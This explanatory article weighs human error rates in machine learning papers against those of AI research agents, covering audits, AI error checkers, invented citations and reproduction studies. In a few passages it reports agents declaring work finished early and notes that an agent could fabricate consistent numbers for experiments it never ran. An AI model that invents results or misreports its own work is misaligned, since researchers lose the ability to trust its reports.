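# Human error rates in machine learning research as a baseline for judging AI agents

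## What counts as an error, and how error rates are compared

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples. Much of its research consists of experiments in which researchers build a new method, run it and report whether it beats the old one. Some of these experiments are now run by research agents, which are language models that plan, write and run code over many steps with little or no human help.

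Research agents make mistakes, such as reporting a number from the wrong run, comparing their method with a weak rival, or drawing a conclusion that their data do not support. Critics take such failures as evidence that agents cannot yet do AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* after two agent-written papers failed expert review. The usual reply is that human researchers make the same mistakes, so agents should be judged against a human baseline, meaning the error rate or score of human researchers. Even people who worry about agents accept that human research has errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) grant this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, though they expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. The dispute therefore depends on the error rates of both agents and humans, and either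 rate can come out high or low depending on what the person counting treats as an error and how hard that person looked.

### One experiment and how it can go wrong

Suppose a researcher has built a new classifier, a program that names the species of bird in a photograph. The researcher has 50,000 photographs labeled with the correct species and splits them into three sets. The classifier learns from the 40,000 training photographs by repeatedly predicting a species, comparing the prediction with the label, and adjusting its internal numbers. The researcher chooses other settings, such as how large each adjustment should be, by trying several values and keeping whichever does best on the 5,000 validation photographs. This step is called tuning. The last 5,000 photographs are the test data. The researcher doesn't use them until the end, because they represent the new photographs that the classifier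 will be used on.

The older classifier is the baseline method, the existing technique that the new one has to beat. It classifies 91.2% of the test photographs correctly, and the new one classifies 92.0% correctly. The difference of 0.8 points, or 40 of the 5,000 photographs, is the paper's main result.

A bug in the code could produce the same gap even if the new classifier is no better. For example, the script that prepares its training data might accidentally copy in 455 of the test photographs. The classifier would get about 415 of these right (91.2%) without training on them, but after memorising them it gets all 455 right, which accounts for the 40-photograph gap. This is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model or its designer before the test and inflates the score.

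Unequal tuning can make a new classifier look better even when the code has no bugs. The researcher tries sixty settings for the new classifier and runs the old one once, with settings that its inventors picked years ago for other photographs. If an afternoon of tuning would have raised the old classifier to 92.0%, the 0.8-point gap comes from the difference in tuning rather than from a better classifier.

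Scores also vary by chance, because a classifier starts from random internal numbers and sees its training photographs in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so different seeds give somewhat different results. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten runs scores on average about 0.77 points above the mean. A researcher who reports the best of ten runs for a new classifier and a single run for an old one would therefore show an average gap of about 0.77 points even if the two were equally good and every reported number were accurate.

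Test photographs also become less reliable as a measure the more often they are used to choose between classifiers. A score of 92% on 5,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points from the random choice of photographs alone. Someone who scores forty variants of the classifier on the test data and keeps the best one selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If the forty were equally good and their luck independent, the winner would still score about 0.8 points above the average. Variants of one program share most of their mistakes, so in practice it takes more tries to gain that much. On a leaderboard, which is a public ranking of methods by their score on a shared test, hundreds of teams can select methods this way. Gains that come from repeated tries against a public test and do not carry over to new data are called leaderboard overfitting.

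A tired doctoral student or an agent could do any of this, and the table in the paper would show the same result each time, 92.0 against 91.2.

### Mistakes, questionable practices, fabrication and unfinished work

Studies of error often count quite different things together. The leaked photographs were an honest mistake, since the researcher meant to keep the piles apart. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, restates the US regulation in its guidance *Honest Error* (2025). The regulation defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest errors and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Most machine learning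 research falls outside these rules, but their distinction between misconduct and honest error is useful in any field.

Reporting only the best of ten seeds is a questionable practice, meaning a choice that flatters the result and that the reader cannot see. The reported numbers come from a real run, but the researcher knows how the other nine turned out. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, list several such practices in machine learning. Researchers look at the test set to decide when to stop training, or keep the best saved copy of a model from several attempts. Some leave difficult examples out of the test, or add tricks at test time that the paper never mentions. It can be hard to tell these practices from honest mistakes. A researcher who never tuned the old classifier may not have thought of it, or may have thought of it and preferred not to find out how well it would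 do.

Fabrication is reporting a result or experiment that never existed, such as a table row for a classifier that nobody trained. A misattributed number is real, but the paper reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run, such as a validation score in the test column. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the paper alone. Distinguishing them requires an integrity check, which uses the code and logs to test whether the paper describes the work that was done and whether its numbers come from that work.

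Intent is a problem because the legal test depends on a state of mind, and nobody has a settled way to establish one for a language model. Defining fabrication by the act alone avoids this problem. The signs that the Office of Research Integrity suggests investigators look for also apply fairly well to agents: whether the problem is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, whether most of the errors push the data towards the hypothesis, and whether the person took reasonable steps to correct the work. An investigator could check an agent's logs for all three.

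Finally, an agent may fail to finish without making any false claim, for example by looping until its time runs out. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, has a category for endless loops separate from its categories for unsound implementation and faulty analysis. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, which is poor research management rather than a false statement, though the reviewers also found conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Human researchers abandon projects too, but abandoned projects rarely become papers, so the rate of unfinished work in the published record is close to zero. A score that counts an agent's unfinished runs as errors but takes its human baseline from published papers will therefore show a higher error rate for agents even if their claims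 are just as accurate.

### Errors and choices that others would not have made

Suppose the researcher with the bird photographs averages accuracy over species, so that a rare owl counts as much as the common sparrow, and the new classifier now loses. Neither average is wrong, so two careful people could choose differently and reach opposite conclusions. Anyone who treats one average as the only correct choice will count the other as an error.

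Some studies use human work as the answer key. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave AI agents a finance task that 164 human teams had already done, which was to test six hypotheses about trends in a large set of futures trades. The task requires choices, such as whether to fit a line through time or average the relative changes, and whether to keep or drop the weeks in which contracts settle. The paper defines an "AI error" as a systematic departure from the distribution of human results. Its authors say that some human choices are debatable, and they take no stance on whether the agents' departures are right or wrong.

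In slides on *AI "Errors"*, O'Donovan (2026) proposed using "AI errors" for clear faults, such as broken code, wrong units or an estimate of a quantity that does not answer the question, and "AI divergences" for defensible choices that most human teams did not make. This seems better than a single category, because a measured departure from human practice does not establish who was at fault. When an agent fails to reproduce a paper's result, whether with the original code or by rebuilding the method, the cause is sometimes the agent's mistake and sometimes a necessary detail missing from the paper. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found both. A spread of answers does not imply mistakes either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts disagreed about as much as human teams do on the same data, even though an AI auditor had judged most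 of their analyses sound.

### Errors per claim and errors per paper

A paper makes many claims, and this alone can make two equally careful researchers look different. Say that each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the rest. A single claim is right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in the paper are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one error is what remains:

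1 − (1 − p)^n

If the error rate per claim, p, is 5%, a paper with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and a paper with 50 claims has a 92% chance. Judged by the share of papers with an error, an agent that writes long papers will therefore look much worse than a person who writes short ones, even if both get 5% of their claims wrong. Conversely, if 64% of papers with 50 claims contain an error, the error rate per claim is only about 2%.

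Real errors are not independent, since one bug in the data script corrupts every number computed from its output. In the extreme case, all 20 claims in a paper are right or wrong together. Only 5% of papers then contain any error, compared with 64% if errors were independent, but each of those papers contains 20 errors. The average is still one error per paper.

*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a Chinese news article on AI audits of the literature, describes a checker that flagged an average of 4.7 errors per AI paper and at least one error in 99.2% of papers. If errors fell on papers at random, an average of 4.7 would put at least one in 99.1% of them, so the high share of flawed papers may add little information beyond the average.

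### What else has to match

A comparison of error rates can fail if people and agents worked or were judged under different conditions, even when both rates use the same unit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. This is difficult in research because people who publish a paper have usually picked a question they thought they could answer, while an agent is usually given one. The time available also differs. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days for questions on which the human authors had spent months.

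A published paper has been through co-authors, reviewers and revisions, while an agent's paper is often a raw draft, so a fair test would compare agents' drafts with human drafts or let the agents revise too. O'Donovan notes that in the finance project with 164 teams, four rounds of peer feedback cut the interquartile range of the human estimates by 47%.

The detector, the person or tool that looks for errors, can distort a comparison more than any of these. Its precision is the share of the claims it flags that are really wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong claims that it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. An AI checker that flags 40 of them, along with 40 correct claims, has a recall of 80%, a precision of 50% and an apparent error rate of 8%. A human reviewer who flags 10 of the wrong claims and no correct ones finds an error rate of 1%. If the checker reads the agents'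 papers and the reviewer reads the human ones, the agents' error rate will look eight times as high even though the true rates are the same.

Low precision is a current problem in AI error checking. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines an AI audit that reported 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett argues that many of these were the checker's own mistakes, and an astrophysicist who looked at a few found that at least one flagged claim was defensible. The audit was advertised as covering 50,000 papers, but the 872 reported errors came from a close look at only 659.

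Error rates must also use the same severity threshold to be comparable, because the threshold greatly affects the rate. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, breaks down the errors in 656 preprints. About 6% had a major error, one that forces the authors to rework a central claim. Including errors with a simple repair, and statements whose intent is clear but whose literal wording is wrong, raises the figure to 64%.

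Human error rates also depend on who is tested. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists common faults in human baselines, including small samples of people who were easy to recruit and no statement of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI's. A hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to a hundred researchers, and O'Donovan compares such runs to one judge passing sentence on different days.

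Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes one from *The Economist* that compared 1,000 agent-written economics papers, 842 of which had a severe error, with 100 papers accepted by leading journals, one in ten of which had a grave error. The magazine warned that the two exercises were not directly comparable. Only the journal papers had passed peer review, the two sets had different checkers, and nobody had matched the definition of "severe" to that of "grave". The error rate for the human papers also depends on what is counted, since one in ten had a grave error but there were about 42 flagged issues per paper.

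## Errors found by reading published papers

The easiest way to estimate how often researchers make mistakes is to read their papers and look for statements that cannot be true. This needs no code or data, so it works on thousands of papers, but it only finds mistakes that show up in the text.

### Numbers that contradict each other

Readers can catch some mistakes with arithmetic alone. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers on software defect prediction, in which a classifier predicts which modules of a program contain bugs. The papers were published between 2000 and 2018 and reported 2,456 results.

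Each result usually consists of several scores, which must be consistent because they are all calculated from the same four counts: buggy modules the classifier flagged, buggy modules it missed, clean modules it flagged and clean modules it passed. Suppose a paper reports a test on 1,000 modules, 150 of them buggy, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The classifier then flagged 120 of the buggy modules and 170 of the 850 clean ones, so its precision, the share of flagged modules that are buggy, must be 120 out of 290, or 41%. If the paper gives a precision of 60%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

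Shepperd and colleagues used a program that calculates what share of the software modules must have been buggy from a paper's reported scores, then compares it with the share stated in the paper. For example, a precision of 60%, a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% imply that about 27% of the modules were buggy, which is inconsistent with a stated share of 15%. The program allowed for a gap of up to 10 percentage points, and 60 results had a larger one. Five other rules caught problems such as scores outside their possible range.

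Across 16 papers, 262 results were inconsistent, about 15% of those that could be checked. Another 715 results were reported with too few numbers to check.

The same audit looked for a common statistical mistake, running many significance tests without correcting for false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a false alarm about one time in twenty when there is no real difference, so 100 such tests should produce about five false alarms. The median paper with significance tests ran 100. Standard corrections exist, but seven of the twelve papers that needed one skipped it or applied it to only some of their tests.

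Of the 49 papers, 22 (45%) had at least one error of either kind. Shepperd and colleagues also give a higher rate, 22 of the 35 papers whose scores they could check. This looks like a mistake, because their table puts three of the 22 among the other 14 papers. The correct rate would then be 19 of 35, or 54%.

These rates come from a small sample that the researchers had collected for another purpose from one area of the field. Some of the papers came from outlets on a list of suspected predatory publishers. The check also cannot distinguish a mistyped digit from a broken experiment. In psychology, an analysis of 250,000 test results cited by Shepperd and colleagues found at least one inconsistent statistic in half of the papers, but only 12% had one that might have changed the statistical conclusion.

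### An AI checker on 2,500 papers

A language model can check parts of a paper that arithmetic rules can't, such as proofs and definitions. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built the checker that the Chinese news article described. They ran it on papers from two of the main machine learning conferences, 1,600 from ICLR (2018 onward) and 500 from NeurIPS (2021 onward), and on 400 from the journal TMLR (2022 onward).

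The checker runs GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, in two passes. In the first, GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and the tables. In the second, it removes the items it classifies as false alarms and marks a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result, alter the interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. A smaller model sorts the mistakes by type. The instructions for both passes exclude matters of judgement, including novelty, writing quality and experimental design. Checking a paper costs less than 50 cents.

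It flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average. Just over half were in the mathematics, 31% were in the text, and the rest were in tables, figures and cross-references. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

The flagged mistakes vary a lot in importance. One paper gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, which would hinder anyone trying to repeat the experiment but probably changes nothing else. A 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control relies on a ratio of probabilities that does not exist for the kind of policy it studies, and this invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. A 2021 paper contains a false theorem, for which the human reviewer found a counterexample with two graphs of two nodes each.

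To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand all 316 errors the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, so the checker flagged the formula as wrong. To measure recall, they took five of their own published papers, made three copies of each, and planted six errors in each copy, 90 in all. They ran the checker three times on each copy. It caught 60% of the planted errors on average, doing best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

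This human check matters because language models will report errors in almost any article. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three openly available models on the full text of articles from eight journals. All three reported clear errors in most of the articles, and one did so in nearly all of them. The share of articles flagged varied far more between models than between journals. GPT-5's flags are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The 263 confirmed mistakes are much better evidence, though the people who confirmed them also built the checker.

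### Correcting for false alarms and missed errors

Multiplying the flags by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the errors that the checker missed:

4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

This estimate is rough because neither correction comes from a representative sample. All 60 papers in the precision check had at least one flag that the checker had marked as potentially substantive. Only about 27% of the 2,500 papers had such a flag, and nobody checked the flags in the rest. If the overall precision were 65%, the estimate would drop to about 5.

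The recall figure was measured on planted errors and is probably too high for real ones, which have already got past the co-authors and reviewers. If the checker catches only 40% of real errors, the estimate rises to 9.7. Even for planted errors, a sample of 90 leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

Recall also depends heavily on the tool. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, so two audits of the same papers could report error rates more than a factor of two apart. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Bianchi and colleagues sorted mistakes by where they appear in a paper, so their categories have no natural place for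 missing information.

Papers seem to contain roughly five to ten objective mistakes each, most of them minor. The estimated share of papers with a substantive mistake is harder to correct, because the checker and the human reviewers disagreed about which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker called 76 substantive and the reviewers called 86 substantive, but they agreed on only 62. The reviewers upgraded 24 mistakes that the checker had called minor, so some papers without a substantive flag probably deserve one. They also downgraded 14, so some papers with a flag may not deserve it.

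### What the text leaves out

A reader of the bird paper would see 92.0% against 91.2%, and both numbers would be consistent with the rest of the paper. The leaked photographs are in the data script, not in the paper. The paper may not mention the sixty settings that the researcher tried for the new classifier or the nine seeds that came out worse. The text sometimes shows that nobody tuned the old classifier, but the GPT-5 checker was told to ignore experimental design, so it would not count that error either.

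Hicsonmez and colleagues describe other faults that readers can find only in the code, such as training on the test data or code that does something different from what the paper describes. Only 40% to 50% of papers come with public code, depending on the conference. The five to ten mistakes per paper therefore include only the errors visible in the paper itself. Attempts to reproduce results can expose some of the faults in the code.

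Text audits also favour papers that report less. Shepperd and colleagues could not check the 715 results reported with too few numbers, and an audit cannot find proof errors in a paper without proofs. A careful, detailed paper could therefore look worse than a vague one.

An agent could match the human error rate on an audit of its paper's text even if its experiments were unsound or it never ran them. Invented numbers can be consistent with each other, and language models are good at producing consistent text.

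### Papers partly written with AI

A human baseline should count only mistakes people made, but researchers have written a growing share of papers with help from language models since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If those models introduce errors, the measured human error rate goes up and agents look better by comparison.

The most visible errors are citations to work that doesn't exist. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented citations from about 1% of the scanned papers (the page gives the number of papers as both 51 and 53). Some of these citations name the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname".

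GPTZero has a commercial interest in reporting many invented citations, though its staff checked each one by hand. At least one of the 100 was a garbled reference to a real paper, which its authors then corrected. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports the NeurIPS board's response that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may have asked a language model to format a half-remembered citation. That is true, but an invented citation does show that a language model contributed to the paper and that nobody checked this part of its output.

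Bad references also predate ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid citation in each year from 2020 to 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these are ordinary human errors that spread by copying. Sixteen papers cite the well-known method AugMix under the same wrong title, probably because the citation button on a reviewing website supplied it. If the earlier rate had continued, it would account for more than half of the invalid citations in 2025.

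Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. The share they could not match stayed roughly flat until late 2022, so they treated that level as ordinary error, including failures of their own matching, and counted only the excess as AI invention. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

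AI-written prose is much more common than invented citations. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for light editing. The track's chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages of about 300 words and classifies each one. It classified every passage as AI-generated in 28.2% of submissions, up from 8.2% the year before (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs rejected 178 submissions without review and, for another 123, asked for evidence that the authors had followed the rule.

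As a control, the chairs ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which predate ChatGPT. None had half or more of its passages flagged. The exact level in 2026 is less certain because it depends on passage length. With passages of about 100 words, the share of submissions with at least 90% of their text flagged was 12.7% instead of 42.7%. But there is little doubt about the trend. In the track for evaluations and datasets, which is closer to ordinary machine learning research, the share of sampled submissions with at least half of their passages flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

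These figures describe the writing in papers, and a researcher can run a sound experiment and let a model write it up. Still, papers from before 2023 look like the better baseline for the errors people make without AI. These older papers also contain errors, including all those that Shepperd and colleagues found, but they have fewer flagged mistakes. NeurIPS papers averaged 3.8 flagged mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, and ICLR papers averaged 4.1 in 2018 and 5.2 in 2025.

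AI writing may explain only part of this rise, or none of it. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file only in 2024, so its recent files contain more text that could have mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues still found an increase when they repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages alone, but hurried work or weaker reviewing could have caused it. The checker may also have more knowledge of older research. Without a search tool, it detected that a 2018 paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. If that knowledge helps it find more mistakes in old papers, the real rise is larger than the measured one.

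The verdict on agents depends on which year's papers they are compared with. If agents' papers averaged 5.2 flags from the same checker, they would match the ICLR papers of 2025 and have 27% more flags than those of 2018. The older papers are better for comparing an agent with an unaided person. The recent ones are more relevant for deciding whether to give work to an agent today, since the alternative is usually a researcher who also uses AI. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 75 of the 86 researchers who answered the question said they used AI.

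### Retractions

Retraction rates give a much lower estimate of human error. A journal or conference retracts a paper by formally telling readers not to rely on it. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that put the retraction rate for AI and machine learning publications at 0.05%, or one paper in 2,000. The GPT-5 checker found a potentially substantive mistake in about 27% of papers, more than 500 times the retraction rate.

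Most of that gap exists because retractions are rare. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found rates from 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 per 10,000 at Hindawi. The rate at ACM, a professional society that publishes much of computer science, was 5.65 per 10,000, but 98.3% of its 354 retractions came from a single incident. Without that incident, ACM would have retracted about six papers from a catalogue that goes back to 1997. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high".

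Machine learning conferences have even fewer ways to correct the record. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no standard way to attach a correction. Authors rarely withdraw a paper, even when they admit a mistake. Some disputes never reach the formal record. The 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece that together from comments scattered across the internet.

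## Attempts to reproduce published machine learning papers

Nobody could find the leaked photographs in the bird example by reading the paper. Someone has to repeat the experiment, either by running the authors' code on the same data (a rerun) or by writing a new program from the paper's description (a rebuild).

### Rerunning the code and rebuilding the method

A rerun of the bird experiment would give 92.0% again, because the script would copy the same 455 test photographs into the training data. This would show that the number came from the code, which makes fabrication very unlikely, but it would not reveal the leak. A rerun would not reveal an untuned baseline method either.

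If a bug in a paper's code raised its published score from 91.2% to 92.0%, a rebuild would probably score about 91.2%, since newly written code is unlikely to contain the same bug. But the rebuilder would see only a 0.8-point gap, which could come from a bug in the original code, a detail the paper leaves out (such as how the photographs were cropped), or a bug in the rebuilder's own code.

Kohler and colleagues distinguish both designs from a robustness check, which applies other reasonable analyses to the same data. In the bird example, a robustness check would show that the new classifier loses the comparison when accuracy is averaged over species.

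The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues for rebuilding methods without the authors' code because a paper should contain what its authors learned. If nobody can get the result without that code, the paper may have left out whatever made the method work. The code may also contain bugs that improve the result.

In an early study published in 2019, machine learning researcher Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%), according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The margin of error from chance alone is about 6 percentage points. A larger problem is that the 93 failures include an unknown mix of wrong papers, vague papers and mistakes by Raff, so the 36% failure rate doesn't show how many papers were wrong.

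### Silent bugs and mismatched code

Reproducers look in particular for silent bugs, which are mistakes in a program that still runs to the end and prints a plausible number. For example, programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on process sentences in batches of equal length, so they fill up the short ones with blanks, known as padding. A 12-word sentence in a batch of length 20 gets eight blanks. If the model labels 9 of the 12 words correctly, its accuracy is 75%. But if the scoring script counts the blanks as correct answers, it reports 17 out of 20, or 85%, and a rerun would give the same result. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a report for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, padding distorted the evaluation in one of the 2026 papers whose problems reproducers confirmed.

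Data leakage is usually a silent bug too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of it from 17 fields of science that use machine learning. Because they collected cases that other researchers had already caught, their survey shows that the mistake is widespread but not what share of papers contain it.

An audit of randomly chosen papers can give an error rate. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, a pipeline in which a language model compares a paper's claims with its code. They drew 100 empirical papers at random from the main track of NeurIPS 2025 and retrieved code for 87. After a second pass tried to refute each finding, 609 discrepancies remained, with a median of seven per paper. AuditOwl rated 388 of them high or medium in severity.

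Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of AuditOwl's 609 findings, drawn from 30 of the papers. They called 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. If those shares hold for the rest, about 550 of the 609 are real and worth mentioning, or roughly six per paper with code, not counting any that AuditOwl missed. AuditOwl's findings were much more reliable than the GPT-5 text audit's flags, about one in six of which failed the human check.

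Most of the discrepancies are missing code or code that does something different from what the paper describes, though Iversen and colleagues also report technical bugs and serious flaws in method. Only 8% of papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced. Without the code, people outside the team can't check how a result was produced, though the result may still be correct.

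The 87% of papers with code is well above the 40% to 50% that Hicsonmez and colleagues gave. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that counting code links in abstracts misses code linked only in the body or supplement. Their classifier, which reads both, found released code for 77% of the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers it could fully verify.

Complaints from people who tried to use the code are another source of evidence. Researchers usually publish code on GitHub, where anyone can publicly report a problem by opening an "issue". *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from 12,686 papers at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. It kept the 1,149 with at least one issue that a language model classed as a reproducibility problem. These papers had 7,553 such issues in total.

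The issues fell into four types: immediate crashes, late crashes, silently wrong setups and silently wrong numbers. Silently wrong setups made up 52% to 59% of the issues at every conference and track. This matters because, unlike a crash, a silently wrong setup gives the user no warning that something is wrong.

The 9% obtained by dividing 1,149 by 12,686 is not the share of papers that are irreproducible. Code that nobody has tried gets no complaints, and a paper can enter the sample simply because many people used its code. Nobody judged whether the complaints were valid. Of the 7,553 issues, 4,286 were closed when Li and colleagues collected them, which may mean that someone fixed the problem or merely explained it. Only 150 of the closed issues had a clear code fix attached.

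Li and colleagues tested whether AI agents could predict the complaints by reading the paper and code without running anything. With up to ten predictions counted, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, pinpointed 25% of the reported issues in the ICLR 2026 papers and made at least a related prediction for 58%. To measure false alarms, they gave the agents code whose authors had already fixed a known problem, and the best agent still reported that problem for 3.5% of papers. This test doesn't count false alarms about other problems.

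### The ICML 2026 reproductions

The largest attempt so far to reproduce machine learning papers ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for the event, asked coding agents to reproduce the main claims of papers accepted at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. According to Abid, 1,221 participants and their agents produced 6,816 logbooks, public records of the code they ran and the results they got. The logbooks covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims.

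The event included both rerunning released code and reimplementing papers. If no code had been released, the agent still had to attempt the paper by writing its own. It could replace a commercial model with a similar open one if the paper wasn't mainly about that model. An experiment at reduced scale counted only as a "toy" result.

A language model judged the logbooks, with instructions to distrust the agent's own verdict. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and every claim held up in 266 papers (12%). About 23% had at least one claim that was falsified in a logbook or had conflicting results across logbooks. Different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, which would be nearly half of that 23% if all of them fall within it.

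About half of the papers had no verified claim, but Abid attributes many of the inconclusive results to missing code or data and to tests that were too small. Agents also varied greatly in effort. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena worked on a paper about detecting deception in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The logbook describes giving five mathematics problems to a commercial model, which solved two. This experiment has almost no bearing on the paper, and JIghomena estimated two toy-scale claims and no verified ones.

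Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Other findings held up. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness, another used a training objective in its code that differed mathematically from the one in its theory, and a third had stopped its experiments too early for the counterexamples to appear. By August several authors had confirmed problems and begun corrections. These confirmed cases are the best evidence of error that the event produced, but they number far fewer than the 500 or so papers in the 23%.

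Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a separate project by SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. SAI tried to reproduce the conference's most selective group of papers, the 168 chosen for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. Its system downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper claim by claim. It completed 105 reproductions, although the article puts the number of papers with public code at 104. More than 40% of the claims held up in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

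The two projects probably measured different things, so the lower rate for the top 0.7% of submissions (8%, against 12% for accepted papers in general) may not mean that they are less reproducible. Huxiu puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the oral papers at about $8,900, and 17 of them would cost more than $100,000. An automated reviewer with a smaller budget will leave claims unconfirmed whether or not they are true. The reported causes of failure also include broken dependencies and public models that have since gone offline, which would stop anyone from confirming a correct result.

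### When the reproducer fails

RECLAIM, a benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, shows how many failed reproductions can be the reproducer's fault. It contains 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers set in advance one number to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and a limit on computing time. They chose the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim.

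The papers fall into three groups by what their authors released. For 34 papers, the agent had the code, data and trained model, so it only needed to run them. For 33, it had code but no trained model and had to train one. For the other 33, it had no code and had to write code for the method.

Four agents tried to reproduce each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest success rate in two groups, reproducing 41% of papers with everything released and 27% of those where the agent had to train the model. Where the agent had to write the code, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 15%, narrowly ahead of DeepSeek's 12%.

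The first group is the most informative because unreleased code can't explain its failures. The researchers had checked by hand that the released files were available, yet every agent failed on most of these papers. Judging from the logs, much of the fault seems to lie with the agents. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rewrote the method and never checked any part of it against a number in the paper. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 24 it could not get the software installed. The failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or declared themselves finished well before running out.

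Some failures may still be due to the papers. For seven papers, the released files and the text gave different values for a setting. In 76 attempts the agent ran the right experiment, but its result fell outside the allowed range. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot say whether the agent, the seed or the hardware caused these misses, because no person reproduced the same papers on the same machines.

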